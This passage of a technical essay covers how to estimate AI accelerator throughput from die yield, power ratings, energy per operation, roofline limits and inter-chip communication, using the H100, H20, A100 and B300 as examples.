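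Yield also falls as dies get larger. Del Sozzo and colleagues mention this as an economic reason to build a GPU from several dies. Each compute die in AMD's MI300X measures about 115 square millimetres, so at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 89 per cent of them have no defects. AMD can test the dies before assembly and leave out the bad ones. NVIDIA's B200 has two dies but gains less from this, because each is about as large as a lithography machine can print.

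### Selling dies with faulty blocks

If a maker sold only perfect H100 dies, it would have to discard more than half of its production at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. To see how much disabling units helps, suppose that half the die's area consists of repeated blocks, any of which the maker can switch off, and that a defect anywhere else ruins the die. With enough spare blocks, the only defects that matter are those in the other half:

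saleable share = exp(−0.5 × 8.14 × 0.1) = exp(−0.407) = 0.666,

or about 67 per cent.

"Enough" turns out to be a small number. The repeatable half of the die has an average of 0.407 defects. The probability of exactly k defects there is exp(−0.407) × 0.407ᵏ / k!, and multiplying by the 0.666 chance that the other half is clean gives the share of saleable dies with k faults. Adding these shares shows how much each spare contributes:

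| Spare blocks | Saleable dies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44.3% |
| 1 | 62.3% |
| 2 | 66.0% |
| 3 | 66.5% |
| Unlimited | 66.6% |

The first spare provides most of the benefit, and a fourth would add almost nothing. The H100 SXM has 12 spare multiprocessors and the A100 has 20, so isolated random defects at this density can't fully explain the number of spares. Some of the extra spares may allow for faults in circuits that several multiprocessors share, for units that are too slow, or for higher defect densities early in a product's life. When the A100 launched in 2020, Tom's Hardware noted that about 85 per cent of its multiprocessors were enabled, compared with 95 per cent on the older V100, and guessed that NVIDIA was saving the better dies for later products.

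The assumption that half the die is repeatable is probably cautious. By the estimates in the previous section, multiprocessors take up about 73 per cent of the A100's die. If the same share applied to the H100, and its maker could disable any faulty part of that area, the saleable share would rise to exp(−0.27 × 0.814), or 80 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because some defects inside a multiprocessor, such as a short circuit in the power supply, can still ruin the die.

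Caches are easier to repair than arithmetic units. Designers add spare rows and columns of memory cells, and if a test finds a faulty row, the factory programs the chip to use a spare. The cache keeps its full capacity, so the repair doesn't show in the specifications. On the A100, shared cache takes up about 12 per cent of the die. If the H100 devotes the same share to cache and the maker can repair any defect in it, only 38 per cent of the area remains vulnerable, and the saleable share of dies rises from 67 per cent to exp(−0.38 × 0.814), or 73 per cent. Switching off a sixth of the cache, as on the 80-gigabyte H100, can save dies with too much damage for the spare rows to fix.

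### From one wafer to saleable chips

Accelerator wafers are 300 mm in diameter. Dividing a wafer's area by the die's area gives too many dies, because rectangular dies leave unusable gaps along the round edge. A common approximation subtracts them:

**dies per wafer ≈ π × d² / (4 × A) − π × d / √(2 × A)**

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term is the ratio of the wafer's area to the die's, and the second is the edge loss, which grows with the wafer's circumference and the size of the dies. For an 814-square-millimetre die, the first term is 86.8 and the second is 23.4, which leaves about 63 whole dies. The exact number depends on the die's shape, the width of the cutting lanes and the margin the factory leaves at the edge, so an estimate can be off by several dies.

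This formula also explains the die costs that Zhang and colleagues published. They put the full A100 die at $151, and their two alternative designs, of 478 and 787 square millimetres, at $80 and $142. The formula gives 62, 117 and 66 dies per wafer, respectively. Multiplying each cost by the number of dies gives $9,360 to $9,372, which must be roughly the wafer price they used, so their costs seem to include edge loss but no yield loss. If only two-thirds of the dies were saleable, each A100 die would cost about $227.

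The next table shows the number of chips and the total throughput from one wafer of H100 dies, assuming half the die area is repairable. For comparison, it also shows the results if the maker sold only perfect dies with all 144 multiprocessors enabled, which would raise the peak per chip from 989 to 1,079 TFLOP/s. One petaFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s.

| Defects per cm² | Perfect dies | Their total, petaFLOP/s | Saleable dies with repair | Their total, petaFLOP/s |
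|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (low) | 42 | 45 | 51 | 50 |
| 0.10 (middle) | 28 | 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.30 (high) | 5 | 5 | 19 | 19 |

Selling chips with 132 multiprocessors gives more total throughput per wafer than selling only perfect chips with all 144, and the advantage grows as defects become more common. Selling partly disabled chips also makes the analyst's estimate less sensitive to defect density. Between the low and high defect-density cases, the number of perfect dies falls by a factor of about eight, but the number of saleable dies falls by a factor of only 2.7.

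These totals are still likely to be too high because they don't account for dies that work but run too slowly or use too much power, wafers lost during production, or damage when the factory joins the die to its memory stacks.

### What is known about defect densities

Foundries treat defect densities as trade secrets and disclose them mostly when they are favourable. The most useful public figures for TSMC date from August 2020, when the technology site AnandTech reported that TSMC had announced 0.09 defects per square centimetre for its 7 nm process and had reached about 0.10 to 0.11 on its 5 nm process. In later presentations, TSMC has mostly compared new processes with older ones at the same stage of development, without giving absolute numbers.

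These figures make 0.1 a reasonable central value for the A100 and the H100, but they come from TSMC, which sells the wafers, and no outside party has published an audit of them. A foundry's average may also reflect phone processors and other small chips more than accelerators. Defect density usually falls during the first years of a process, so the right value for a given chip depends on when TSMC made it.

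For SMIC, the public evidence consists mainly of yields attributed to unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's latest AI chips were functional, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. To convert such a yield into a defect density, an analyst needs the die's area and a definition of "functional". For a die of 650 square millimetres, a 40 per cent yield means

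- D = −ln(0.4) / 6.5 = 0.14 defects per square centimetre if functional dies have no defects at all, or
- D = −ln(0.4) / (0.5 × 6.5) = 0.28 if half the area is repairable and functional includes repaired dies.

The same calculation with the earlier 20 per cent yield gives a defect density, D, of 0.25 or 0.50. Even if the reported yields are accurate, D is still uncertain by a factor of two. Packaging losses or dies rejected for low speed would lower the yield without adding defects, so both calculations would overstate D. This uncertainty also affects estimates of Huawei's total production based on wafer counts.

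A reported yield is often more useful than a defect density for estimating a total, since the analyst can multiply it directly by the number of dies. The analyst needs the defect density to predict the yield of a different die. In that case, the analyst should use the same formula and the same assumption about repair both to derive the density from the first die's yield and to predict the second die's yield.

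### The H100 and the H20

According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA based the H20 on the same die design as the H100 and reduced its performance to satisfy US export limits. The H100 SXM's dense 16-bit peak is 989 TFLOP/s, 6.7 times the H20's 148 TFLOP/s. Tom's Hardware reports that the H100 is 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as the H20 in AI work, but the lower number comes from listing the H100's dense 16-bit rate as 495 TFLOP/s, which is its TF32 rate.

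A specification table in 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* gives a rough check that the H20's die is the same size as the H100's. It lists a total processing performance of 2,368 and a performance density of 2.9, two measures from the export rules. Performance density is total processing performance divided by die area, so the area should be 2,368 / 2.9, or about 817 square millimetres. Because the 2.9 is rounded, the area could be anywhere from 803 to 831 square millimetres, which includes the H100's 814.

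NVIDIA never disclosed how many multiprocessors are active on the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports 78, based on a result in the Geekbench benchmark database. That is 59 per cent of the H100 SXM's 132, but the H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's throughput, so NVIDIA must have limited something else as well.

A lower clock is unlikely to explain the H20's low tensor throughput. Each H100 multiprocessor performs 2,048 multiply-accumulates per cycle on its tensor cores. With 78 multiprocessors at that rate, the H20 would need a clock of only 0.46 GHz to deliver its 148 TFLOP/s. But its general-purpose cores are rated at 44 TFLOP/s for 32-bit work, which would require 2.2 GHz. That is above the H100's 1.98 GHz, so one of the reported numbers may be slightly wrong, but the 32-bit rating still rules out a clock anywhere near 0.46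 GHz.

The H20's published rates would fit if NVIDIA had limited each multiprocessor's tensor cores to a quarter of their normal rate, or 512 multiply-accumulates per cycle. The clock would then be 1.85 GHz, close to the 1.83 GHz of the H100's tensor cores. The H20's 64-bit rate also suggests that NVIDIA limited particular functions. Scaling the H100's general-purpose 64-bit rate of about 33 TFLOP/s by the number of multiprocessors would give about 20 TFLOP/s, but the H20 is rated at 1 TFLOP/s.

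NVIDIA left the H20's memory system almost intact. The chip has 60 megabytes of shared cache, the full amount on the die, and its memory delivers 4.0 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100 SXM. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, November 2023) estimated that the H20 would be over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. This is compatible with the H20's much lower peak arithmetic rate, because text generation depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

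Die area therefore gives no useful lower bound on throughput. The H20's compute density is 0.18 TFLOP/s per square millimetre, less than half that of the older A100. Using that density as a floor for the fictional accelerator with a 600-square-millimetre die would give 109 TFLOP/s, a fifth of the 550 that the tester measured. 0.18 is also only the lowest density in this comparison, and NVIDIA could have made it lower by disabling more of the chip.

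An analyst who estimates compute from the number of wafers a company bought also needs to know which products it made from them. At the middle defect density, one wafer yields 42 saleable dies, which provide 42 petaFLOP/s as H100s but only 6.2 petaFLOP/s as H20s.

### Can disabled capacity be recovered?

Nobody can recover a unit with a physical defect, but many disabled units work. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the half of an H100 die made up of repeated units contains an average of 0.4 defects, and at 0.3 it contains only 1.2. Nearly all of the H20's 66 inactive multiprocessors therefore probably worked when the factory disabled them, unless NVIDIA makes the H20 mainly from unusually bad dies.

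Whether someone could turn disabled units back on depends on how the maker disabled them. The maker can burn tiny fuses in the silicon to permanently record which units the chip may use. It can also set the limit in firmware, which is easier to change, although makers often have the chip check a digital signature before accepting new firmware. A fuse setting that the firmware only reads may be easier to override than one that physically cuts off a unit.

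In 2010 the website TechPowerUp reported that owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950, a consumer gaming card, could enable its disabled units by installing the firmware of the more expensive HD 6970. NVIDIA accidentally removed the mining limit on another consumer card, the RTX 3060, but that limit capped speed and didn't disable any units. For the A100, the H100 and the H20, there is no well-documented public case of anyone restoring disabled multiprocessors or lifting a limit on the tensor cores. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that these changes are impossible, since anyone who succeeded might have reason to keep quiet.

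A chip with restored units might also be unreliable or slower than expected. The buyer may not have the maker's test results, which show which units are faulty, and the circuit board and cooling may not support the extra power. An analyst assessing the H20 can report its peak as 148 TFLOP/s and note separately that the same die reaches 989 TFLOP/s in an H100 SXM. The higher figure is what the silicon design can do, and using it to estimate the performance of an H20 in service would require evidence that someone had removed the limits.

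## What power draw reveals

Every operation uses energy, so a chip's power supply limits its throughput whatever its die looks like:

**throughput ≤ power ÷ lowest achievable energy per operation**

Dividing a chip's power in watts by its throughput in TFLOP/s gives its energy per operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule, because a watt is one joule per second. The H100 SXM has a thermal design power (TDP) of 700 watts and a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, or 0.71 pJ per operation. The A100, with 400 watts and 312 TFLOP/s, comes to 1.28 pJ.

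These figures use the chip's whole power rating, so they include the energy for memory, wiring and control as well as arithmetic. They also combine two ratings that the chip may never reach at the same time. Applying another chip's ratio to an unknown chip gives an estimate, not an upper bound, because the unknown chip may be more efficient.

### Dynamic power and leakage

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, separate the power of a chip into a dynamic and a static part. (CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all processors.) Dynamic power goes into charging and discharging transistors and wires as their signals change between 0 and 1:

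**dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency**

Capacitance is the charge the transistors and wires hold per volt. Activity is the share of that capacitance the chip charges in an average clock cycle, typically about 10 per cent.

At a fixed voltage, raising the frequency increases power and throughput by the same factor, so the energy per operation stays the same. Lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.75 volts, however, cuts the dynamic energy of each operation by 31 per cent. Slower clocks need less voltage, so a chip usually does more arithmetic per joule when it runs below its top speed.

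Much of the capacitance is in the wires. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that attributed about half of dynamic power to wires, and they think the share has grown since. Transistors have shrunk, but a centimetre of wire has about the same capacitance as in 2007.

Static power is mostly leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. Ho and colleagues calculate that a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak 520 watts if it used an older type of transistor. Using published values for FinFETs, the finned transistors that chipmakers adopted in the 2010s, they get about 0.01 watts. This lower figure is probably far too low for a data-centre GPU, because fast transistors leak more than low-power ones and leakage rises with temperature. Still, a 2014 study that they cite found that leakage accounted for under 2 per cent of a processor's energy.

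### Energy per operation across chips

The next table gives the ratio of rated power to peak throughput for accelerators from four process generations. The power ratings come from the makers, except that the TPU v4 figure is the highest power Google measured and the Rubin figures come from press reports of two power settings. Rubin's throughput is preliminary.

| Chip | Process | Power, W | Peak TFLOP/s | pJ per operation |
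|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 300 | 125 | 2.40 |
| AMD MI100 (2020) | 7 nm | 300 | 185 | 1.62 |
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 400 | 312 | 1.28 |
| Tesla D1 (2021) | 7 nm | 400 | 362 | 1.10 |
| Google TPU v4 (2021) | 7 nm | 192 | 275 | 0.70 |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM (2022) | 5 nm generation | 700 | 989 | 0.71 |
| Microsoft Maia 100 (2023) | 5 nm | 700 | 800 | 0.88 |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 5 and 6 nm | 750 | 1,307 | 0.57 |
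| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 5 nm generation | 1,000 | 2,250 | 0.44 |
| NVIDIA B300 (2025) | 5 nm generation | 1,100 | 2,250 | 0.49 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 3 and 6 nm | 1,400 | 2,517 | 0.56 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | 1,800 to 2,300 | 4,000 | 0.45 to 0.58 |

Energy per 16-bit operation fell by a factor of 3.4 between the V100 and the H100, but progress has since slowed. The figure is even higher for the B300 than for the B200, because NVIDIA raised the power rating but not the 16-bit rate. Chipmakers now get more of their gains from shorter number formats. Microsoft rates its 2026 Maia 200 at more than 5,000 TFLOP/s for 8-bit work within 750 watts, or at most 0.15 pJ per operation, compared with 0.35 pJ for the H100 at 8 bits.

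Published growth rates depend on the number format and on whether tensor cores are included. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that 32-bit throughput per watt, excluding tensor cores, had doubled every 3.0 years among machine-learning accelerators. Del Sozzo and colleagues include tensor cores and report that 16-bit throughput doubled every 1.43 years, while TDP took about 15 years to double. If the 16-bit throughput and TDP trends describe the same chips, 16-bit throughput per watt doubled about every 1.6 years.

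The process node explains only part of the improvement. *Defying Moore* uses relative power values of 0.61 for 7 nm, 0.43 for 5 nm and 0.43 for 3 nm, so moving a design from 7 to 5 nm should cut its energy by about 30 per cent. The H100 uses 45 per cent less energy per operation than the A100, so a substantial share of the saving came from NVIDIA's redesign. The values also imply no saving between 5 and 3 nm, and AMD's ratios for the MI300X and MI355X are nearly equal. This is only weak evidence for the values, though, because AMD also raised the clock speed.

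At 7 nm alone, the ratio ranges from 0.70 to 1.62 pJ, a factor of 2.3. Using measured power for the TPU v4 makes it look more efficient than its rated power would, since a chip's rating is usually somewhat above its highest measured draw. Without the TPU v4, the factor is about 1.5.

### Arithmetic and data movement

The engineer Mark Horowitz published the best-known breakdown of energy use by operation in 2014, for 45 nm circuits. A 16-bit floating-point multiplication took about 1.1 pJ and an addition 0.4 pJ. Reading 64 bits from a small cache took about 10 pJ, and fetching them from main memory took 1,300 to 2,600 pJ. A fetch from main memory could therefore use over a thousand times as much energy as a multiplication.

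Both energy figures have fallen since then, but arithmetic is still a small part of the total. Multipliers became 2.1 to 3.2 times as efficient between 45 nm and 7 nm. If adders improved as much, a 7 nm multiply-accumulate takes 0.47 to 0.71 pJ, or 0.23 to 0.36 pJ for each of its two operations. That is 18 to 28 per cent of the 1.28 pJ the A100 uses per operation.

Ho and colleagues give more recent approximate values:

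| Action | Energy, pJ |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 0.15 |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Reading or writing one bit in main memory | 5 |
| Moving one bit to another chip | 1 to 10 |

By these values, arithmetic accounts for about a fifth of the H100's 0.71 pJ per FLOP. If the chip could use all 700 watts for arithmetic, it would reach about 4,700 TFLOP/s, almost five times its rated peak.

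No chip can get near that ceiling, because moving numbers to the arithmetic units also takes energy. A 16-bit multiply-accumulate needs two new inputs, or 32 bits. Fetching them from main memory each time would take 160 pJ, or 80 pJ per operation, and would limit a 700-watt chip to about 9 TFLOP/s. To reduce the memory energy per operation to the 0.15 pJ used by the arithmetic, the chip has to use each number it fetches more than 500 times. Tensor cores and systolic arrays make this possible by using each number in many multiplications, but the registers, caches and wires that hold and carry the numbers also use energy.

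Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured how much of an A100's power draw depends on the data it processes. They multiplied 16,384 × 16,384 matrices of 64-bit numbers, first with random entries and then with the same value in every position. Repeated values hardly change the signals in the circuits, so most of the switching in the data path stops. Power fell from 398 to 239 watts. At 19.4 TFLOP/s, that 159-watt difference is about 8 pJ per 64-bit operation.

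The other 60 per cent of the power did not depend on the data. The 40 per cent that did covers the whole path from memory through the caches and registers to the tensor cores, so the arithmetic units alone should account for less. Bhalachandra and colleagues conclude that redesigning the data path could improve efficiency by at most a factor of 1.7 on the same manufacturing process.

### The limit for conventional chips

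Ho and colleagues also estimated how efficient CMOS chips could ever become. They start from Landauer's principle, the physical result that erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Reliable switching needs more energy, so they assume 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules each time a transistor switches. In their model, a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches, depending on how much control circuitry comes with the multiplier.

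The estimate also includes the energy for charging the wires between transistors, with voltages from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Repeated random sampling from all these ranges gives a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 0.0034 pJ each, which is about 207 times as efficient as the H100.

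One standard deviation in this estimate is a factor of five in either direction, so the limit could plausibly be 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The conversion from 4 bits to 16 also affects the estimate. On the H100, halving the number of bits halves the energy per operation instead of quartering it. If that held down to 4 bits, the divisor would be 4 and the limit would be about 830 times the H100's efficiency.

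The estimated limit applies only to chips that turn the energy of each switch into heat, as today's chips do. Experimental designs that recover some of this energy could exceed it. The limit is too loose for checking a data sheet, since it would allow a 300-watt chip to reach 88,000 TFLOP/s.

### An unknown 300-watt chip

Suppose an analyst knows only that an accelerator has a TDP of 300 watts and comes from a 7 nm process. With the A100's efficiency, its peak would be

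300 × 312 / 400 = 234 TFLOP/s.

With the ratios of other 7 nm chips, the estimate would be 185 TFLOP/s (MI100), 272 TFLOP/s (Tesla D1) or 430 TFLOP/s (TPU v4). It is therefore fair to put the result at about 234 TFLOP/s, with a range from 185 to 430.

The true value could lie outside that range. For a firmer upper limit, the analyst can assume that the chip spends all its power on arithmetic, at 0.23 to 0.36 pJ per operation. This gives a limit of roughly 830 to 1,300 TFLOP/s, and an honest claim of 16-bit throughput should not exceed it.

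The A100 provides a test of the method. NVIDIA sells it as a 400-watt module and as a card with 80 gigabytes of memory, whose TDP Gregersen, Patel and Choukse give as 300 watts in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*. Both products use the same die, and NVIDIA rates both at 312 TFLOP/s. Scaling the module's rating by TDP gives an estimate of 234 TFLOP/s for the card, which is 25 per cent too low.

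Power draw is more useful for spotting implausible claims. If the fictional accelerator with the 600-square-millimetre die had a TDP of 400 watts, its claimed 1,200 TFLOP/s would mean it used only 0.33 pJ per operation. That is a quarter less than the B200 uses, although the fictional chip's process is no newer than the H100's. At half the claimed rate, it would use 0.67 pJ per operation, close to the H100's level, so the maker probably again quoted a sparse or 8-bit figure.

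### What a power rating measures

TDP tells a server designer how much heat to remove. It doesn't state how much power the chip draws at its peak throughput, and a maker can choose different values for the same silicon:

| Chip with the H100 die design | Power, W | Peak TFLOP/s | pJ per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 700 | 989 | 0.71 |
| H100 NVL | 400 | 835 | 0.48 |
| H100 PCIe | 350 | 756 | 0.46 |
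| H20 | 400 | 148 | 2.70 |

The ratios of peak throughput to power differ by a factor of almost six. The two cards are more efficient because they run at lower clocks and voltages, but their ratios are also inflated because NVIDIA calculates the peak at the boost clock, whether or not the power limit lets the card hold it. The H20 has a low ratio because NVIDIA limited its tensor cores but kept its fast memory. An analyst who applied the H100 SXM's ratio to the H20's 400 watts would get 565 TFLOP/s, nearly four times the true peak.

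Operators can also change the limit. NVIDIA describes the H100's TDP as configurable, and Microsoft designed the Maia 100 for 700 watts but planned for 500 watts in its data centres. At 500 watts, the Maia 100's ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.63 pJ.

The power rating usually covers more than the compute die. On the H100 it includes the memory stacks in the package and the parts of the module that convert the supply voltage. At 5 pJ per bit, moving data at the H100's full memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second would use about 134 watts, almost a fifth of the rating. Servers also have to power processors, fans and network equipment. Gregersen and colleagues note that a server with eight H100s needs a supply of 10,000 watts, or 1,250 watts per GPU. Dividing 1,250 watts by the H100's peak throughput would make the chip look no more efficient than an A100.

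### Slowing under heavy load

When a chip reaches its power limit, its firmware lowers the clock and voltage until power falls back within it. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, measured this on NVIDIA's B300, which had a 1,100-watt limit on their machines. They were building training software at the Allen Institute for AI and wanted to know why very large matrix multiplications ran more slowly than smaller ones.

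Each GPU multiplied matrices in batches of 16 and was timed after eight seconds of continuous work. As the matrices grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 rows each, the median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and throughput fell from 1,366 to 1,163 TFLOP/s. The work per clock cycle hardly changed, so the lower clock explains the loss. The power limit was active in 99.3 per cent of the readings, and overheating did not contribute to the slowdown.

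The faster result is only 61 per cent of the B300's rated 2,250 TFLOP/s, and the slower one is 52 per cent. A single large multiplication ran somewhat faster, at about 1,410 TFLOP/s. At the work per cycle that Tao and colleagues measured, the chip would need a clock of about 1,900 MHz to reach its rated peak, which the power limit did not allow under this load.

At 1,100 watts, the B300's measured rates under load work out to 0.78 to 0.95 pJ per operation, well above the 0.49 pJ that its ratings imply. The gap may be smaller on other chips, but it means that ratios based on ratings predict rated throughput better than the throughput a chip can sustain.

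Short tests can hide the slowdown. Tao and colleagues compared two ways of doing the same batch of multiplications. One took 29 per cent longer than the other in short runs, but only 6 per cent longer under sustained load.

### How input values affect power and speed

In Bhalachandra and colleagues' test, an A100 ran slightly faster on matrices with identical entries than on random ones, although it used much less power. It reached 19.4 TFLOP/s at 239 watts with identical entries and 18.6 TFLOP/s at 398 watts with random ones, so someone who saw only the power readings would have guessed that the random run was faster. The random matrices brought the chip almost to its 400-watt limit, which probably explains why it slowed down.

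Power draw depends on how the values in a matrix are arranged as well as on the values themselves. When Bhalachandra and colleagues made half of each matrix zero but spread the zeros evenly among random numbers, the chip used as much power as with fully random matrices, because the signals still changed at nearly every step.

Gregersen and colleagues tried many more patterns on a 300-watt A100, in four number formats, and changed its power by up to 38 per cent. Sorting the entries, using numbers with similar bits and setting some entries to zero each reduced power. But adding zeros to sorted matrices could raise it again. The V100 and the H100 showed similar trends. The time per multiplication stayed almost constant throughout, but Gregersen and colleagues had chosen a matrix size at which the A100 did not consistently throttle.

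Tao and colleagues found a much larger effect on speed, and they found it by accident. One of two programs they were comparing seemed faster, but it was multiplying by whatever numbers happened to be left in memory. With the same starting values in both programs, the advantage disappeared. They then timed a B300 on multiplications of fixed size and changed only the weights. Dividing the number of operations by their times gives these rates:

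| Weights | Batch of eight multiplications, TFLOP/s | One large multiplication, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normally distributed | 1,133 | 1,423 |
| Random signs, equal size | 1,354 | 1,456 |
| One constant value | 1,707 | 1,445 |
| All zeros | 1,862 | 1,811 |

Using zeros cut the batch's time by 39 per cent, probably because fewer bits change, so the chip uses less power and can keep a higher clock speed. However, Tao and colleagues did not record power or clock speed in this test, and a constant value sped up the batch but hardly affected the single multiplication. They also timed only five repetitions in a single run, so the percentages may not apply to other B300s.

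The best matrix values to use depend on the purpose of the test. A test with random numbers resembling a real model's weights measures the throughput a user can expect. Zeros can give a better lower bound on peak throughput, provided the hardware doesn't skip them, because they draw less power and so allow a higher clock speed. The 550 TFLOP/s measured on the fictional accelerator is a valid lower bound either way, but if the tester used random matrices, a second run with zeros might raise it.

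## From peak throughput to usable throughput

In Tao and colleagues' tests, NVIDIA's B300 reached only 52 to 63 per cent of its peak throughput on large matrix multiplications, even with nothing else running. Real AI workloads usually get less. Training a large language model typically uses 20 to 50 per cent of the peak, and generating text for a single user can use less than 1 per cent. The remaining throughput is lost when the arithmetic units wait for data from memory or other chips, work on matrices too small to fill them, or sit idle because of software delays and failures.

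### The roofline rule

A chip can multiply numbers only as fast as its memory delivers them. The roofline rule, which the computer scientist Samuel Williams and colleagues published in 2009, turns this into an upper bound. In the form given in *RooflineBench* (2026), it is

**attainable throughput = the smaller of peak throughput and memory bandwidth × operations per byte**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can exchange with its HBM. Operations per byte is a property of the program. The roofline model is named after the shape of its graph, which slopes upwards while memory is the limit and then becomes flat at peak throughput.

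Dividing peak throughput by memory bandwidth gives the ridge point, the number of operations per byte at which the limit shifts from memory bandwidth to compute. It is 989 / 3.35, or about 295, for the H100 SXM and 148 / 4.0, or 37, for the H20. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) gives about 590 and 74 because it uses the chips' 8-bit peaks, which are twice as high.

Multiplying two 16-bit matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes about 1.1 trillion operations. If the chip reads each input once and writes the result once, it moves three matrices of 134 million bytes each, so it performs about 2,730 operations per byte. At that ratio, memory bandwidth could support 9,100 TFLOP/s on the H100 and 10,900 on the H20. Both figures exceed the chips' peak throughput, so the peak is the limit on both. The H100 needs at least 1.1 milliseconds and the H20 at least 7.4, or 6.7 times as long.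 Real chips fetch some data more than once, but both have enough spare memory bandwidth for that.

### Generating text one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate each token, the chip has to read all the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It uses each weight in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, and a 16-bit weight takes up two bytes. That is one operation per byte, so the roofline rule limits the H100 to 3.35 TFLOP/s, or 0.3 per cent of its peak, and the H20 to 4.0 TFLOP/s. A model with 30 billion weights can therefore generate at most 56 tokens per second on the H100 and 67 on the H20. The H20's limit is 19 per cent higher, despite its lower peak throughput, because its memory is 19 per cent faster.

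Serving several users at once improves the ratio, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token. If the weights were the only data to read, the upper limits for the same model would be:

| Users served at once | H100, tokens per second | H20, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 67 |
| 16 | 893 | 1,067 |
| 44 | 2,457 | 2,467 |
| 64 | 3,573 | 2,467 |
| 128 | 7,147 | 2,467 |

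The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 45. In practice, the H20 can stay ahead beyond about 45 users, because a chip also has to read stored results from each user's conversation so far, and users can't share those. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their blocks of weights (the experts) for each token. In Liu's example, each token uses 8 of 256 experts in a layer, but 64 users together need about 87 per cent of them. The chip therefore reads most of the model but does little arithmetic with each part. Liu calculates about 11 operations per byte for a model with 671 billion parameters serving 64 users, which would limit the H100 to 37 TFLOP/s and the H20 to 44.

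The chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so this step has many operations per byte and favours the H100. For one user of the 30-billion-parameter model, the H20 is 2.9 milliseconds faster than the H100 on each token of the answer but 0.34 milliseconds slower on each token of the prompt. The H20 therefore finishes first unless the prompt is more than about eight times as long as the answer.

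These are upper limits, and fast chips can fall far short of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that, in tests with one user, the H100 reached a median of only 26 per cent of the speed its memory should allow. NVIDIA's L4, with less than a tenth of the bandwidth, reached 69 per cent. A likely reason is the fixed time needed to start each small step of the calculation, which faster memory doesn't shorten. If these delays explain the H100's whole shortfall and the H20 has the same delays, the H20's advantage over the H100 for a single user shrinks from 19 per cent to about 4.

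### Communication between chips

Large models need many chips, and the links between chips are much slower than HBM. In the cluster used for *AsyncHZP* (2025), each accelerator could exchange about 400 gigabytes per second with others in the same server. Links between servers carried 25 gigabytes (200 gigabits) per second.

The roofline rule also works for links, using operations per byte sent instead of per byte read. In a common form of training, every chip has a copy of the model, processes different text and then averages its proposed changes to the weights with those of the other chips. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and the averaging usually requires each chip to send about four bytes per weight. A chip that processes T tokens between exchanges therefore performs about 1.5 × T operations per byte sent. An H100 on a 25-gigabyte-per-second link needs about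 39,600 operations per byte to reach its peak, so it must process at least 26,000 tokens between exchanges.

Engineers can also give each chip different layers of the model and pass the data along, as on an assembly line. The later chips then have nothing to do at the start of each round and the earlier ones nothing at the end. With p stages and n small batches of data, the idle share is

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + n).

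Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) splits its model into eight stages for training. With 16 batches, the formula gives an idle share of 7 / 23, or about 30 per cent, which matches the paper's figure. Giving each chip six smaller groups of layers instead of one large group reduced the idle share to 6.8 per cent.

Communication can take more time than arithmetic. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute profiled further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The team reports that, before it optimised the software, communication took up 52 per cent of the chips' total running time.

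### Matrices that do not fill the hardware

Arithmetic units work in blocks of a fixed size, so when a matrix doesn't fill a block, some units do no useful work. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, in which one dimension of the attention calculation, which relates each token to earlier ones, is 64. Google's recent TPUs have 256×256 grids, so a matrix 64 wide fills a quarter of the grid and the hardware pads the rest with zeros. The Pangu team avoided this problem in a later model, described in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by making the matrix dimensions multiples of 256. The matrix unit in an Ascend chip works on 16×16 blocks, so those dimensions still divide evenly after the team splits a matrix across several chips.

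NVIDIA's H100 has a similar restriction. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, its main matrix instruction always processes 64 rows. A single token fills only one of them, which would limit the H100 NVL to 835 / 64, or 13 TFLOP/s. Memory is still the tighter limit, because it allows only 3.9 TFLOP/s for a single user.

### Model FLOP utilisation

The usual measure of how much of the peak a workload uses is model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

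**MFU = operations the model needs ÷ (peak throughput × time)**

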